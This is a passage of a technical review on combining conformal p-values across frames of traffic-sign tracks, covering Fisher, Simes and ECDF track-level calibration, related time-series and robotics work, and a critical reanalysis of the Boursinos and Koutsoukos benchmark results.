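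Simes's rule, which is Hommel's rule without the correction factor, needs neither repair. It gives 0.16 for the true label and 0.02 for the wrong label with steady evidence. Like the Cauchy rule, it is exact for independent and for identical p-values. It is also valid under a form of positive dependence in which a larger p-value makes larger values of the others more likely. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values of independent inputs have this property.

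Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2026), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, conclude that rules valid under arbitrary dependence are needlessly weak for such inputs. Any of those rules that ignores the order of the p-values gives a value at least as large as Simes's rule. Simes's rule can itself be improved, and they note that Fisher's corrected test works better when there are many weak signals.

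All these results concern independent new inputs that share a calibration set. The corrected Fisher test does not account for similarity between consecutive frames, which is the larger problem for a track. Simes's rule would remain valid if the frames' p-values had the required positive dependence. That seems plausible for similar images, but Chen and colleagues doubt that such assumptions usually hold in practice.

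### Fisher's rule for unfamiliar time series

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) applies Fisher's rule to time series in a different way. Its detector, also called CODiT, raises an alarm when a window of consecutive inputs does not resemble the training data. The detector examines the order of the frames because some unusual windows look normal frame by frame, for example when a camera freezes or a car starts to skid.

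CODiT trains a neural network on clips of ordinary driving to recognize whether a clip has been sped up to double speed, shuffled, reversed, reversed only in its second half, or left unchanged. The network's prediction error is the nonconformity score. For a new window of 16 frames, CODiT draws 20 alterations at random, computes a conformal p-value for each and combines the 20 values with Fisher's rule. The p-values therefore come from repeated tests of one window rather than from successive frames.

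To keep the calibration examples independent, Kaur and colleagues take one random window from each calibration recording. They repeat this for each of the 20 p-values, so each has its own calibration set. They argue that the p-values are therefore independent and that the probability of a false alarm on a single window is at most ε.

This argument does not account for the window that all 20 tests share. The random alterations make the p-values independent for a fixed window, but some ordinary windows are harder for the network than others, and a hard window tends to lower all its p-values together. The draws also repeat, since at least one of the five alterations must appear four or more times in 20 draws.

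One of the driving experiments had 13 calibration recordings, so no p-value could be below 1/14. If the errors differ mainly between recordings, an ordinary new recording has a 1/14 (7.1%) chance of being the most extreme of the 14. Its window could then get the smallest possible p-value under all 20 alterations, and Fisher's rule would combine these into a p-value below one in a million. A detector set to allow one false alarm in a thousand could therefore have a false-alarm rate of up to 7%.

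Kaur and colleagues measured false alarms on recordings of cars driving without skidding. They randomly split 48 recordings into 34 for calibration and 14 for testing, and repeated this five times. The average false-alarm rate was in line with ε at all ten levels from 0.05 to 0.5. Five identical p-values would have produced a rate of 16% at ε = 0.05, so the p-values were probably far from completely dependent. But the test combined only five p-values per window, reused the same 48 recordings in every split and did not include levels below 0.05. It also calibrated on all overlapping windows (about 862), whereas the theory requires using only one per recording.

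In simulated driving, the detector ranked a random foggy window as more unusual than a random clear one 99.7% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the best earlier detector tested. Its performance improved as the number of p-values grew. This ranking depends only on the product of the p-values. Independence matters only for converting that product into a false-alarm rate.

Several of the same researchers later used adaptive conformal prediction for dependent data instead of combining p-values. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) state that time series violate the exchangeability that ICP needs. Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the significance level after each observed error or success. Its guarantee covers the long-run average error rate and requires no assumption about how the inputs depend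 on one another.

They also made the newer monitor predict safety violations, such as a collision, rather than unfamiliar inputs, because unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. In their simulation, for example, a controller that balances a pole on a cart coped well on average with changes in the pole's mass. The monitor can correct itself because it soon gets feedback on whether its prediction was right, whereas a car that is still identifying a traffic sign gets no such feedback.

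## Calibrating the combined value on whole sequences

Fisher's rule turns a product of p-values into a single p-value by calculating how often independent frames would give a product that low. A team with enough labelled tracks can instead compute the product for the true label on each track kept out of training, then count how many of those products are as low as the new track's product. This count reflects any dependence between real frames, so the team doesn't have to model it.

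Boursinos and Koutsoukos calibrate the combined value with an empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF). They choose a rule for combining the K p-values in a window, such as their sum, product, minimum or maximum, apply it to held-out sequences using the true label, and store the results. For a new window, they apply the same rule to each candidate label's p-values. The ECDF then gives the share of stored values at or below the result, which is the label's combined p-value. They used 10% of their sequences for testing and 20% of the remainder, or 18% of the total, for the ECDF. They used the rest for training and frame-level calibration.

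### Conformal prediction with tracks as examples

The ECDF method is ICP applied a second time, with whole tracks as the examples instead of frames. The combined value plays the part of the nonconformity score, except that low values indicate a poor fit. Suppose there are G held-out tracks. Let Cᵢ be the combined value of track i with its true label, and C(y) the combined value of the new track with candidate label y. With the usual correction of adding one, the track-level p-value is

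p(y) = (1 + number of held-out tracks with Cᵢ ≤ C(y)) / (G + 1).

Each track contributes one window, and the same rule selects it in every track, for example "frames 9 to 12".

To see why this p-value is valid, hold the trained network and the frame-level calibration scores fixed. Every track then goes through the same calculation, from images to frame p-values to one combined value. If the G + 1 tracks are exchangeable, so are their combined values for the true labels. The rank argument for single frames then applies to tracks, and without ties

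P(p-value of the true label ≤ ε) = ⌊ε(G + 1)⌋ / (G + 1) ≤ ε.

Ties can only lower this probability.

The argument holds however the frames within a track depend on one another. Scores may fall steadily as the car approaches the sign, for example, which would violate the hierarchical exchangeability of Lee and colleagues.

The frame p-values do not have to be valid either. Clustered calibration frames or near-duplicates in the training data may make them too small, but this affects held-out and new tracks alike, so the track-level comparison corrects for it. Even frame p-values of zero do less harm. If 8 of 99 held-out tracks have a product of zero for their true label, a new track with a product of zero gets a track-level p-value of 0.09.

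Any combination rule gives a valid result, but a poor one excludes few wrong labels. The team has to fix the rule, the window length and the window's position before it looks at the held-out tracks. Boursinos and Koutsoukos tried four rules with eight window lengths each. If a team used the tracks that supply the ECDF to pick the best of these 32 combinations, those tracks would no longer be exchangeable with a new one. The held-out tracks must also stay out of the frame-level calibration set. Otherwise ICP would compare their frames with themselves and give them larger p-values than a new track gets, which would push the error rate above ε.

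Exchangeability between tracks is a weaker assumption than exchangeability between frames, but it can still fail. If 99 held-out tracks come from only ten drives, and all the tracks from a drive have the same combined value because of the weather, the tracks are clustered by drive, just as frames are clustered by track. The error rate at ε = 0.05 is then 9.1%, as it was with ten tracks of identical frames. A team that expects drives to differ this much should take one track from each drive.

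### An example with 99 tracks

This example multiplies the p-values from a window of four frames for each of the three labels in the earlier tables. The counts in the fourth column are invented but plausible for frames that are neither independent nor identical.

| Label | Frame p-values | Product | Held-out tracks with a product as low | Track-level p-value | Fisher's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
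| True label | 0.30, 0.22, 0.04, 0.50 | 0.00132 | 14 of 99 | 0.15 | 0.103 |
| Wrong label, steady evidence | 0.02 in every frame | 0.00000016 | 0 of 99 | 0.01 | 0.00012 |
| Wrong label, one clear frame | 0.001, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.00012 | 5 of 99 | 0.06 | 0.021 |

At ε = 0.05, the prediction set contains the true label and the wrong label with one clear frame. At ε = 0.1, it contains only the true label. Fisher's rule would exclude both wrong labels at ε = 0.05, but its actual error rate would be above 5% for dependent frames.

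The steady wrong label gets a p-value of 0.01, whereas no merging function for unknown dependence could go below 0.02. Calibration can go lower because it uses the held-out tracks, where four p-values of 0.02 in a row are rarer for a true label than one such p-value.

But 0.01 is also the smallest p-value that 99 tracks can produce. A value as small as Fisher's 0.00012 would require at least about 8,000 tracks, however strong the evidence. A team working at ε = 0.001 needs at least 999 labelled tracks in addition to those it uses for training and frame-level calibration. With the split that Boursinos and Koutsoukos used, even 99 held-out tracks require 550 sequences in total.

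Controlling the error rate for each class separately requires more held-out tracks. The traffic-sign data have 43 classes, so separate calibration would take at least 817 tracks at ε = 0.05 and 4,257 at ε = 0.01. A single ECDF for all classes requires far fewer, but it controls only the average error rate over classes.

Using few calibration tracks also makes a deployed system's error rate uncertain. With G = 99 independent calibration tracks and ε = 0.05, the error rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points across calibration sets and exceeds 8% for about one set in ten.

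### The missing one and the overlapping windows

Unlike this exact version, the 2022 method does not add one to the numerator and denominator. It may also differ in the number of windows taken from each held-out sequence, which Boursinos and Koutsoukos do not state.

Without the added ones, the error rate is (⌊εG⌋ + 1)/(G + 1). For 99 tracks this equals 5% at ε = 0.05 and 1% at ε = 0.01, so omitting the ones does no harm at those levels. With 100 tracks, the error rate at ε = 0.05 is 5.9%. As with single frames, the relative excess over ε is greatest when ε is small. At ε = 0.001, the error rate with 99 tracks is 1%, ten times ε.

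A 30-frame track contains 27 overlapping four-frame windows, so 99 tracks would yield 2,673 stored values. An ECDF that pools them all can return p-values well below 0.01, but this precision is false because the values come from only 99 signs. The bound for clustered calibration frames also applies here, so if the new window is a random one from its track, the error rate exceeds ε by at most (1 − ε)/(G + 1), even without the added ones. For 99 tracks this is just under one percentage point, which is tolerable at ε = 0.05 but could nearly double the error rate at ε = 0.01.

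Pooling all the windows in a track also has the advantage of giving a more stable threshold than using one, unless the windows are all alike. With a more stable threshold, the error rate varies less between calibration sets.

Lee and colleagues give a correction that keeps this advantage. Each track has a total weight of 1/(G + 1), divided equally among its windows, and the remaining 1/(G + 1) counts as a value more extreme than any other. In terms of p-values, the formula becomes

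p(y) = (1 + sum over tracks of the share of windows with a value ≤ C(y)) / (G + 1).

The smallest p-value is again 1/(G + 1). Coverage is at least 1 − ε and, if no two tracks share a value, at most 1 − ε + 2/(G + 1), so with 99 tracks and ε = 0.05 it is between 95% and 97%. The windows of a track come in a meaningful order, so the result holds for a randomly chosen window but not for each position.

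That restriction matters for a car that decides early, when the sign is hardest to read. ICP could reject the true label in the first window of every track and still keep its average error rate over 27 windows below 5%, since one window in 27 is 3.7%. To prevent this, a team can store a separate ECDF for each position, with one value per track. Each position then has its own guarantee, and the same 99 tracks can be used for all of them.

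### One window or the whole track

A guarantee for each position does not cover a car that looks at all of them. With four-frame windows, the car computes 27 prediction sets on a 30-frame track, and each misses the true label with probability up to 5%. The probability of at least one miss is also up to 5% if the misses always coincide, but it can reach 100% if they never do. This matters if the car stops as soon as only one label remains in a prediction set, because it then selects the window after seeing the evidence.

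One remedy is to divide the error rate among the windows, as the Bonferroni rule does. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) does this for a robot that has to avoid moving agents. To cover the agents' positions at T future time steps with total error δ, it computes each region at level δ/T. The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) notes that 95% confidence over 5 steps requires the 99% quantile of the calibration scores at each step, and 20 steps require the 99.75% quantile, which often makes the intervals too wide to be informative. For 27 windows and ε = 0.05, the level for each window would be 0.0019. With 99 tracks no p-value can be that small, so no label would ever be excluded.

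The alternative is to store the lowest combined value that each held-out track reaches in any of its windows. Call it Lᵢ for track i. At every window of the new track, the p-value for label y is then

p(y) = (1 + number of held-out tracks with Lᵢ ≤ C(y)) / (G + 1).

The car can compute this before the track ends. The true label's p-value falls to ε or below in some window exactly when its lowest value over the track does, and by the rank argument this happens with probability at most ε. The car can therefore stop collecting evidence at any frame, including one it picks because the evidence looks strong. It can also discard a label permanently once one set excludes it, because the true label stays in every set of a track with probability at least 1 − ε.

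The drawback in the example is a larger p-value for every label. Suppose the true label's product falls to 0.00000016 or lower in some window of 2 of the 99 tracks, and to 0.00012 or lower in some window of 12 of them. The steady wrong label then has a p-value of 0.03 instead of 0.01 and is still excluded at ε = 0.05. The p-value of the wrong label with one clear frame rises from 0.06 to 0.13.

| Guarantee | Tracks needed to exclude a label at ε = 0.05 | At ε = 0.01 |
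|---|---|---|
| One window chosen in advance | 19 | 99 |
| All 27 windows, using each track's lowest value | 19 | 99 |
| All 27 windows, using Bonferroni | 539 | 2,699 |

Using the lowest value also adapts the threshold to the dependence between windows. If all the windows of a track have the same combined value, the stronger guarantee holds with the same threshold as for one window. If the windows are independent, the threshold is nearly as strict as Bonferroni's. Overlapping windows of one sign should lie between these cases.

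Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026) compare both approaches on a related problem in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*. A Kalman filter estimates the changing state of a system, such as an object's position and speed, from noisy measurements. It also calculates the uncertainty of each estimate, but this calculation can be badly wrong when the filter's model of the system is inaccurate. The true state stays hidden during operation, so the filter, like a car identifying a sign, gets no feedback on its errors. Weisman and colleagues therefore calibrate on complete recorded trajectories with known states. They do this either separately at each time step or with the largest score of each trajectory, which corresponds to the lowest combined value here.

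Their simulations had a target error of 5%, with trajectories of 100 steps for scalar states and 50 for vector states. In the hardest scalar case, where the filter had the wrong model, the uncalibrated 95% intervals missed the state at 91% of time steps. Calibrating each step separately reduced this to 4.9%. For whole trajectories, calibrating on the largest score gave error rates of 4.7% to 5.0% in the four scalar settings, compared with 2.5% to 5.0% for Bonferroni. Its intervals were 6% and 9% narrower than Bonferroni's in the two linear settings and practically as wide in the two nonlinear ones. The larger benefit was that it used 1,000 trajectories instead of Bonferroni's 10,000.

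With vector-valued states, the error rates for whole trajectories were less regular, ranging from 3.0% to 6.8% across systems and methods. The guarantee also covers only as many time steps as the calibration trajectories contain.

If the lowest values nearly always come from distant, blurred views, a single threshold for the whole track will suit those views and be needlessly lenient when the sign is close. A team could rescale the values for each position before taking the lowest, as long as it learns the scale from other tracks. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) fits weights for this rescaling by optimization and reports much tighter regions than Bonferroni. The improvement was larger in one of its two case studies, where prediction errors probably had longer tails. But Weisman and colleagues found that a method with learned time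 weights gave wider intervals than the unweighted version in all four scalar settings. Learning the weights used 10% of the data. With only a hundred or so tracks, a fixed scale is probably safer.

*Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) extends the guarantee to the times between measurements of a moving object, assuming a known limit on the object's speed. If a measurement lies 1 metre from the predicted position and the object moves at no more than 10 metres per second, then a tenth of a second later it is at most 2 metres from that prediction. Each such bound is scaled by the expected error at that time, and the largest scaled bound is the trajectory's single score. Traffic signs do not need this extension, because the label cannot change between frames.

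### A robot that asks for help

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) use sequence-level calibration to decide when a robot should consult a person. A large language model proposes several next steps for a task and assigns a probability to each. The prediction set contains the steps whose probability reaches a calibrated threshold. If the set contains exactly one step, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

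In a robot task with several steps, unlike with traffic signs, each action changes what the robot sees next, which violates exchangeability. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one example and score it by the lowest probability that the language model gives to any correct step. A sequence passes the threshold exactly when every step passes. The robot can therefore build its prediction sets one at a time, without knowing what comes later, and the correct steps will all be in their sets with the intended probability.

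At each step of a calibration task, every earlier action was correct, so a mistake would take the robot into situations that the calibration does not cover. The proof therefore follows the robot only up to its first mistake. As long as the prediction set contains the correct step, the robot either performs it or receives it from the person, and the task continues as the calibration tasks did. The robot can make a mistake only if the set lacks the correct step, and calibration bounds the probability that this ever happens during the task.

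The robot is then guaranteed to complete at least a share 1 − ε of new tasks. This guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, so it applies to a deployed robot and not only on average. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration tasks and δ = 0.01, which for ε = 0.25 requires calibrating at a stricter level of about 0.20. The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, the text given to the language model describes the scene accurately, and the robot can physically carry out the chosen step.

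In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, and the language model knew only some of those preferences. The target was 75% success, and the robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials. The standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the result is consistent with the guarantee, but 50 trials are too few to test it closely. The robot asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. Without help, it succeeded in only 38% of trials. With a simpler method, which adds options until their probabilities reach a fixed total, the robot had a similar success rate but asked for help at 72% of the steps. Labelling 400 examples for tasks with several steps took about four hours.

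A car can keep only the labels that appear in every set so far, because all the frames of a track share one label. This robot cannot use the set from one step to rule out options at the next, because each step of its task has its own correct answer.

### Tracks that fit no known class

The guarantees above assume that the true label is among the candidates. If the network was not trained on a sign's type, none of the candidates is correct, and consistent frames may build up strong but misleading evidence for the closest known class.

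Pekala and colleagues addressed this problem in 2014, eight years before the traffic-sign study. They combined conformal prediction with sequential hypothesis testing, which adds up evidence after each measurement and stops once it is strong enough to choose a class. They used the combination to detect tracks that are novel as a whole relative to the statistical model. According to their analysis and experiments, it performs as well as the original sequential test, which is optimal, when there are no novel tracks, and provides an error-rate guarantee when there are.

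Track-level p-values offer a simple warning of the same kind. If every label has a p-value of ε or less, the prediction set is empty and the car can report an unfamiliar sign. For a sign of a known type, the probability of this false alarm is at most ε, because an empty set excludes the true label. If the p-values use each track's lowest value, the same bound covers all the windows of the track together. There is no similar bound on how often the car will recognize a new type of sign as new, since it can closely resemble a known one.

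## Whether combined p-values were valid on traffic-sign sequences

Boursinos and Koutsoukos tested 13 combination rules on traffic-sign sequences: four merging functions, four rules that assume independent frames, the Cauchy rule and four ECDF rules. They concluded that combining p-values can recover the validity that ICP loses on sequential data. Several rules brought the error rate closer to ε, but the study's measure of success cannot establish validity. ICP probably lost validity because of how the images were divided between training and testing, rather than because of the order of the frames.

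The criticisms below come from a reanalysis of the published figures and are not findings of the study. Some depend on assumptions about details the 2022 paper does not specify.

### The benchmark and the experiment

The sequences come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public set of 51,840 images in 43 classes. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe building it from about ten hours of daytime video, recorded at 25 frames per second. They dropped tracks with fewer than 30 images and classes with fewer than nine tracks, then took 30 evenly spaced images from each longer track. The longest tracks had about 250 images, so neighbouring frames in the benchmark can be a third of a second apart. Neighbouring frames of raw video would usually be more alike. A window of nine benchmark frames covers between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds of driving.

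According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Dataset* page, each physical sign occurs only once in the benchmark. The official training set groups its images by track. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, count 1,307 tracks and 39,209 images in the training set. The official test set has another 12,630 images, with no information about their order.

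Boursinos and Koutsoukos describe the data as sequences plus individual images. If they drew on all 1,307 tracks, their 10% test sample held about 131 tracks, or 3,930 frames, and they used about 235 more for the ECDFs, leaving about 941. They combined the remaining tracks with 90% of the individual images and split the result 5:1 into a proper training set and a calibration set. The other 10% of the individual images, about 1,263, formed a second test set for single-frame ICP.

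The classifier is a siamese network, two copies of one network with the same weights. Each copy turns a 30 × 30 pixel image into a list of 256 numbers. Training adjusts the weights so that images of the same class end up close together and images of different classes end up at least a fixed margin apart.

The nonconformity score divides an image's distance to the average position of the candidate class by its distance to the nearest average of any other class. If an image lies 2 units from the "stop" average and 8 from the next nearest, its score is 0.25 for "stop" and 4 for the other class. The car only has to store 43 averages, which keeps the computation fast.

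To measure accuracy, Boursinos and Koutsoukos labelled each image by its nearest neighbours among the training images. These labels were correct for 96.2% of the training images, 95.0% of the validation images, 95.5% of the separate test images and 92.3% of the frames in the test sequences. Single-frame ICP kept to its chosen error rate on the separate images but exceeded it on the sequences.

### The reported calibration errors

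Boursinos and Koutsoukos summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average absolute difference between the observed error rate and ε, for ε from 0.001 to 0.2 in steps of 0.001. For single-frame ICP on the sequences, the ECE was 0.042.

The next table gives their results for three of the eight window lengths. The last column is a calculation for comparison, not a result of the study. It shows the ECE each rule would have if the single-frame p-values were valid and all nine frames of a window had the same p-value.

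| Rule | 2 frames | 5 frames | 9 frames | 9 identical frames, valid p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × arithmetic mean | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.050 |
| e × geometric mean | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.064 |
| K × minimum (Bonferroni) | 0.090 | 0.166 | 0.216 | 0.089 |
| Maximum | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Fisher | 0.086 | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.127 |
| Stouffer | 0.126 | 0.235 | 0.285 | 0.222 |
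| Stouffer, recent frames weighted | 0.111 | 0.208 | 0.252 | 0.203 |
| Minimum, Beta distribution | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.089 |
| Cauchy | 0.052 | 0.065 | 0.071 | 0 |
| ECDF of the sum | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0 |
| ECDF of the product | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0 |
| ECDF of the minimum | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| ECDF of the maximum | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0 |

With nine frames, seven of the 13 rules have a lower ECE than single-frame ICP. The four ECDF rules have a lower ECE than single-frame ICP at every window length. Fisher's and Stouffer's rules do badly and get worse as the window grows.

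### A low calibration error is not validity

Validity only requires that the error rate not exceed the significance level, but ECE also counts deviations below that level. A predictor that always returns all 43 labels never makes an error, so it is valid. Its ECE is 0.1005, the average of the 200 significance levels. An invalid predictor that makes twice as many errors as allowed at every level has the same ECE.

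A rule whose only fault is being too cautious cannot have an ECE above 0.1005. Fisher's rule with five or nine frames and both versions of Stouffer's rule exceed this limit, so each makes too many errors at some significance levels. An ECE below 0.1005 does not show whether a rule makes too many errors or too few.

The direction of the maximum's calibration error can be inferred. This rule rejects a label only if it would be rejected on every frame, so a longer window should make errors rarer. Its ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.065 as the window grew, which means the error rate fell further below ε. With nine frames, the error rate averaged roughly 3.6%, while ε averaged 10%. The maximum therefore looks worse than single-frame ICP in the table, although it probably came closer to satisfying the guarantee.

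An average over 200 levels can also hide large violations at the strict levels a safety system would use. Suppose the error rate is 4.9% for every ε up to 0.049 and equals ε above that. The ECE is then 0.006, as good as the best result in the table, but at ε = 0.001 the error rate is 49 times what it should be. A network that is confidently wrong about a few tracks could produce this pattern. Boursinos and Koutsoukos plotted the error rate at each level for only one combination rule, the ECDF of the minimum, so readers cannot check the other rules for such violations.

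### Two rows for nearly the same rule

The table's two rows for the minimum p-value contradict each other. With nine frames and ε = 0.05, Bonferroni rejects a label if its smallest p-value is at most 0.00556, and the Beta version rejects it if that p-value is at most 0.00568. Even at ε = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.0222 and 0.0245. Two rules this similar must have similar error rates. The Beta version has an ECE of 0.016, so Bonferroni's cannot be much above 0.025, but it is listed as 0.216.

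The most likely explanation is that the Bonferroni row shows the plain minimum, without the factor K. For two frames, this can be checked against other rows. At any ε, the share of windows whose smaller p-value is at most ε plus the share whose larger p-value is at most ε equals the sum of the error rates on the two frames, because both sums count a window once for each of its p-values that is at most ε.

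If the single-frame error rate was above ε throughout, it averaged about 14.3% over the 200 levels (10.05% plus 4.2 points). The two shares should therefore add up to about 28.5%. If the row shows the plain minimum, its error rate averaged about 19.1%, which leaves 9.4% or 9.5% for the maximum. This fits the maximum's ECE of 0.014, which means its average error rate must be within 1.4 points of 10.05%. If the row shows the printed formula instead, the figures would add up only if very few windows had a smaller p-value between 0.1 and 0.2.

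A slip of this kind is believable because the paper has others. The Cauchy formula has an error in its sum, and the definition of the training loss reverses the labels, so the loss as printed would push images of the same class apart. The row should not count as evidence against Bonferroni. If the Beta row is right, Bonferroni was about as well calibrated as the better rules in the table.

### Why doubling the mean worked so well

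Twice the arithmetic mean had the lowest ECE of any rule, a suspiciously good 0.006 with four or five frames. With valid single-frame p-values, the rule should be too conservative, because the factor of 2 allows for the worst possible dependence. Identical frames would give an error rate of ε/2 and an ECE of 0.050. Two independent frames would give an ECE of 0.094, and longer independent windows would bring it even closer to 0.1005.

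This rule's error rate can reach ε only if frames that resemble one another give the true label low p-values about twice as often as valid p-values would. The factor 2 therefore seems to have cancelled a different error, because the single-frame p-values were already too small. The two errors happened to be of similar size on this data. Correcting the single-frame p-values would make the rule too cautious and raise its ECE, while the error rate would exceed ε again if they were worse.

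The results for Fisher's and Stouffer's rules support this reading. With nine frames, their ECEs are 0.208 and 0.285. If the frames were identical and their p-values valid, the ECEs would be only 0.127 and 0.222. Positive dependence within the window is therefore unlikely to explain the whole excess.

The ECDF rules correct both problems, but the study does not include an ECDF rule for a window of one frame. Such a rule would recalibrate the single-frame p-values on held-out tracks without combining them, and it might have lowered the ECE just as much. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the improvement in calibration came from combining frames and how much from using held-out tracks.

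The comparison with the single-frame baseline may also be uneven. If the evaluation used only full windows, each track yields 22 nine-frame windows, which contain 198 p-values in total. Only 21 of these, or 11%, come from the first six frames, which make up 20% of the baseline. Early frames are the hardest, so longer windows would be evaluated on easier data.

### What about 131 tracks can show

Errors within a track are correlated, so the 3,930 test frames are equivalent to a much smaller sample of independent frames. If a valid predictor gives every frame in a track the same p-value, its error rate averaged over the 200 levels has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points with 131 tracks. If the correlation between frames is 0.5 instead, the standard error is 1.5 points. The baseline's excess of 4.2 points is therefore between 2.0 and 2.8 standard errors. Chance is unlikely to explain all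 of the excess, but it could explain a good part.

Even a perfectly valid predictor would have a positive ECE on so few tracks. Its ECE would average about 0.020 if the frames were identical and 0.014 if their correlation were 0.5. For an ECDF rule, which also depends on the 235 or so tracks that supply the ECDF, the averages would be 0.024 and 0.018. The ECDF rules' reported ECEs, from 0.008 to 0.030, are about what one would expect if the rules are valid, but they could also occur if the true error rate were off by a percentage point or two.

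These figures do not support a ranking of the better rules. For example, Boursinos and Koutsoukos observe that the ECDF of the minimum beats the Beta version in windows longer than six frames, but the difference is at most 0.006. The study tested all the rules on the same tracks, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise than comparisons with ε, but it used only one random split. Repeating the experiment with 20 different random splits would have shown how much the ranking depends on which signs are in the test set.

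An earlier experiment makes it harder to attribute the single-frame excess to chance. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, used the same benchmark with a triplet network, which learns from three images at a time instead of two. Accuracy was 98.6% on separate images and 94.8% on sequences. At ε = 0.017, ICP missed the true label in 1.7% of the separate images and 5.6% of the sequence frames. If each track were entirely right or entirely wrong, which is the extreme case, about seven of the 131 tracks would have failed, compared with about two expected at that ε. A valid predictor would fail on that many tracks or more less than 1% of the time.

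### Signs the network had already seen

Both studies attribute the difference between their two test sets to the dependence between successive frames, but something else must distinguish the sets. Single-frame ICP processes each frame separately, so shuffling all the frames of the test sequences would not change any p-value, the accuracy or the error rate.

Every image in the benchmark belongs to a track. Stallkamp and colleagues shuffled the official test images so that competitors could not infer a sign's class from other images of the same track. The 12,630 images are therefore 421 complete tracks in random order. If these are the "individual images" of the 2022 study, a random split puts pictures of the same physical sign in both the training and test data. For each individual test image, the proper training set would contain about 22 of the other 29 pictures of that sign, and the calibration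 set about four. The test sequences, however, show signs that appear nowhere else in the data.

This would explain the drop in accuracy from 95.5% to 92.3%, because recognizing a familiar sign from a slightly different distance is easier than recognizing a new one. The drop alone could also be chance, since its standard error is about 2 points. The 2021 study found that errors were most frequent in the early, low-resolution frames of a sequence, but distance is a poor alternative explanation for the drop because the separate images contain near and far views in the same proportions as the sequences.

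Single-frame ICP may also have made excess errors because its calibration set contained signs already seen in training. In 2021, Boursinos and Koutsoukos shuffled the remaining frames before dividing them between training and calibration, so the calibration frames had near-duplicates in the training set. This tends to make the p-values of new signs too small. The 2022 paper doesn't describe how it made its 5:1 split, but its 95.0% accuracy on validation images is closer to the result for familiar signs than to the 92.3% for new ones, which suggests that frames from the same track were again split between the two sets.

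The silhouette measures how well the network separates the classes, on a scale from −1 to 1. It compares an image's average distance to its own class with its average distance to the nearest other class. In the 2022 results, it was highest on the test sequences, at 0.51, compared with 0.44 on the separate images, even though accuracy was lower on the sequences. This may be because the 131 tracks provide only about three signs per class. Many images in a class are then near-copies of one another, which makes the class look compact without making it easier to recognize.

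Stallkamp and colleagues had warned about this problem. Their official split keeps all images of a sign in the same set, because otherwise the sets "could not be considered stochastically independent". The explanation remains an inference until someone splits the data by physical sign and remeasures the single-frame error rate. If that rate matches ε on new sequences, apart from sampling error, no combination rule was needed to recover validity.

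### Later work on the same benchmark

Groß and colleagues did split the benchmark by track, with 522 tracks for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. Their method, an uncertainty wrapper, estimates the probability that a classifier's label is wrong, and does not use conformal p-values. A decision tree groups images by conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and each group gets an upper bound on its error rate from the calibration data. Because the benchmark has no weather records, Groß and colleagues added these conditions to the images artificially.

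They tested ten-frame sections of each track and, at each frame, chose the label that had occurred most often so far. This reduced the share of wrong labels from 7.89% for single frames to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% at the tenth frame. They then compared several ways of estimating the probability that the chosen label was wrong.

The simplest rule multiplies the error estimates of the individual frames, so two frames with a 5% chance of error give 0.25%. This assumes independence, as Fisher's rule does, and the resulting estimates were badly overconfident. Groß and colleagues attribute this to conditions that stay constant or change slowly along a track and cause the same mistake repeatedly. Using the highest estimate so far almost eliminated overconfidence but made the estimates far too cautious. Using the lowest was more accurate but somewhat overconfident.

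A second decision tree, trained on features of the whole sequence, gave the best result. The main features were the share of frames that agreed with the chosen label and the total certainty of those frames. The tree's Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, was 0.0356, compared with 0.0490 for multiplying the estimates and 0.0498 for using only the newest frame's estimate. The product scored slightly better than the newest frame's estimate despite being much more overconfident. Here too, a single measure that penalizes both overconfidence and underconfidence obscured the overconfidence, which is the dangerous kind of error.

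The single-frame estimates were well calibrated on the held-out tracks, and almost all of their deviation was on the cautious side. This weakly supports the view that dependence between frames does not by itself spoil single-frame calibration when no sign appears on both sides of the split. The support is weak because the wrapper uses upper bounds, which make its estimates cautious by design. Also, one calibration track yields 280 images after the artificial changes and a group in the tree needs only 200, so a bound could in principle be computed from images of a single sign.

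No one appears to have published an independent repetition of the 2022 experiment. The dissertation *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Learning Enabled Components* combines p-values in the same way and describes its monitors as well calibrated, but it belongs to the same line of work. The benchmark is public, and repeating the experiment would need only modest computing power. A repetition should keep each physical sign in one set, report the error rate at every ε and include an ECDF for single frames.

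## Deciding when to accept a prediction

A car can drive at only one speed, so it has to turn the combined p-values into a single label or decline to answer. The obvious label is the one with the highest p-value. To decide whether to trust it, Boursinos and Koutsoukos use two numbers that Gammerman and Vovk proposed as a summary of a conformal prediction. Credibility is the highest p-value of any label, and confidence is one minus the second-highest. (Confidence in this sense is not the probability that a classifier assigns to its label.)

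### Credibility and confidence

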